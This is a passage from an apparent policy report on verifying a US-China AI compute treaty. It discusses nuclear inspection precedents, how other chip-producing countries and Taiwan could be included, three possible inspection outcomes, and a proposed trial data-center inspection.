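West Germany and other countries with civilian nuclear industries raised a similar complaint while the Non-Proliferation Treaty was under negotiation. They feared that inspections would expose their industrial secrets and put them at a commercial disadvantage. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. The offer helped to show that the United States would accept for its own industry what it was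 asking of others, although the difference in status remained. India still refused to join and later built nuclear weapons.

A capacity-based AI treaty would start from a stronger position on this point, because the two leading powers would get the heaviest inspections from the beginning. The treaty would lose much of that advantage if the two could block inspections at home. A government in Birch might accept an American and Chinese veto over the treaty's rules, but it would have good reason to reject a treaty that let the two inspect everyone else and refuse inspections themselves.

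Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other countries by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. That may be enough for small countries that rent most of their computing, but it is less convincing for countries with their own chip industries. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials or memory that the two powers need, and could reasonably ask for seats on the Council in return.

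Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, so a treaty that tracks new chips needs inspectors in Taiwan's factories. But China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not accept it as a member state. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities without requiring Taiwan to be a member. A similar arrangement might work for chip factories if the United States and China both wanted it to.

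Inspectors from the treaty body, rather than American and Chinese officials, could review code from third countries and report only whether it followed the rules. This might win over several of these countries. The two powers would lose access to foreign trade secrets, but the loss would be small because other countries are unlikely to offer that access willingly.

### How far the two might go

| Outcome | What the two powers would accept | Share of world AI compute under heavy inspection | Main weakness |
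|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceptance | The same graded rules as everyone else, enforced by an international body | Nearly all | Neither government has offered any inspection |
| Inspection of each other only | American and Chinese teams at each other's large sites | About 82% | Other countries could continue without limits |
| Lighter measures first | Incident alerts, shared test methods and trial visits | None at first | The two might never go further |

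The United States and China seem very unlikely to fully accept the heaviest inspections for now. A US administration that opposes global AI rules would have to agree to them, the Chinese government would have to be willing to reveal its weaknesses, and 67 US senators would probably have to vote for the treaty. A serious AI accident could change that, but negotiators can't base their plans on one.

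Mutual inspection is more realistic than inspection by an international body. It fits the pattern of past two-country treaties, and neither government would have to trust an outside organization with its secrets. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. An agreement that put each country's inspectors in the other's data centers would be an example of such a pact.

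This outcome leaves out about 18 percent of the world's computing capacity, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for 36 frontier clusters of 100,000 chips each. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two could use that time to bring in other countries, and they would have a better case if they had already accepted inspectors themselves.

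Of the three outcomes, the two governments are now pursuing only lighter measures. Research on verification may be a good next step. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compared the risks of working with a rival in several research areas and judged verification mechanisms particularly well suited to cooperation. Rivals need to trust the same equipment, which is easier if both have helped design and test it.

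Some of this work has begun outside government. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a team that includes American and Chinese scholars, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. They group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In this report's terms, resident inspectors would roughly fit the first group, re-runs of declared jobs the second, and monitoring devices built into a data center the third. Shih and colleagues regard the three as complementary. That should help negotiators, because a government that refuses resident inspectors might still accept a device on its network cables. They also caution that the methods vary in maturity and that any practical arrangement needs more testing and talks with public authorities.

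Private scientists have prepared the way for official inspections before. In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismographs near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later, each government measured one of the other's nuclear explosions with its own equipment, in Nevada and Kazakhstan. That experiment helped them agree on how to verify a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of tests. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

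AI negotiators don't have sixteen years, since chip stocks are growing 2.6-fold a year and better algorithms keep reducing how large a cluster must be to be dangerous. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an initial system that is openly incomplete, with legal powers and precedents that let governments close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. Expanding such a system would be easier than creating one during a crisis.

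Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree on a trial in which each country chooses one civilian data center that does not train frontier models. For a month, technicians from both countries would run power meters and network taps there, while the owner planted some unauthorized jobs for them to find. Each government could record what the instruments detected and what other information they exposed. The trial would require little trust, and both governments would learn how much they would give up by accepting the heavier levels of inspection.
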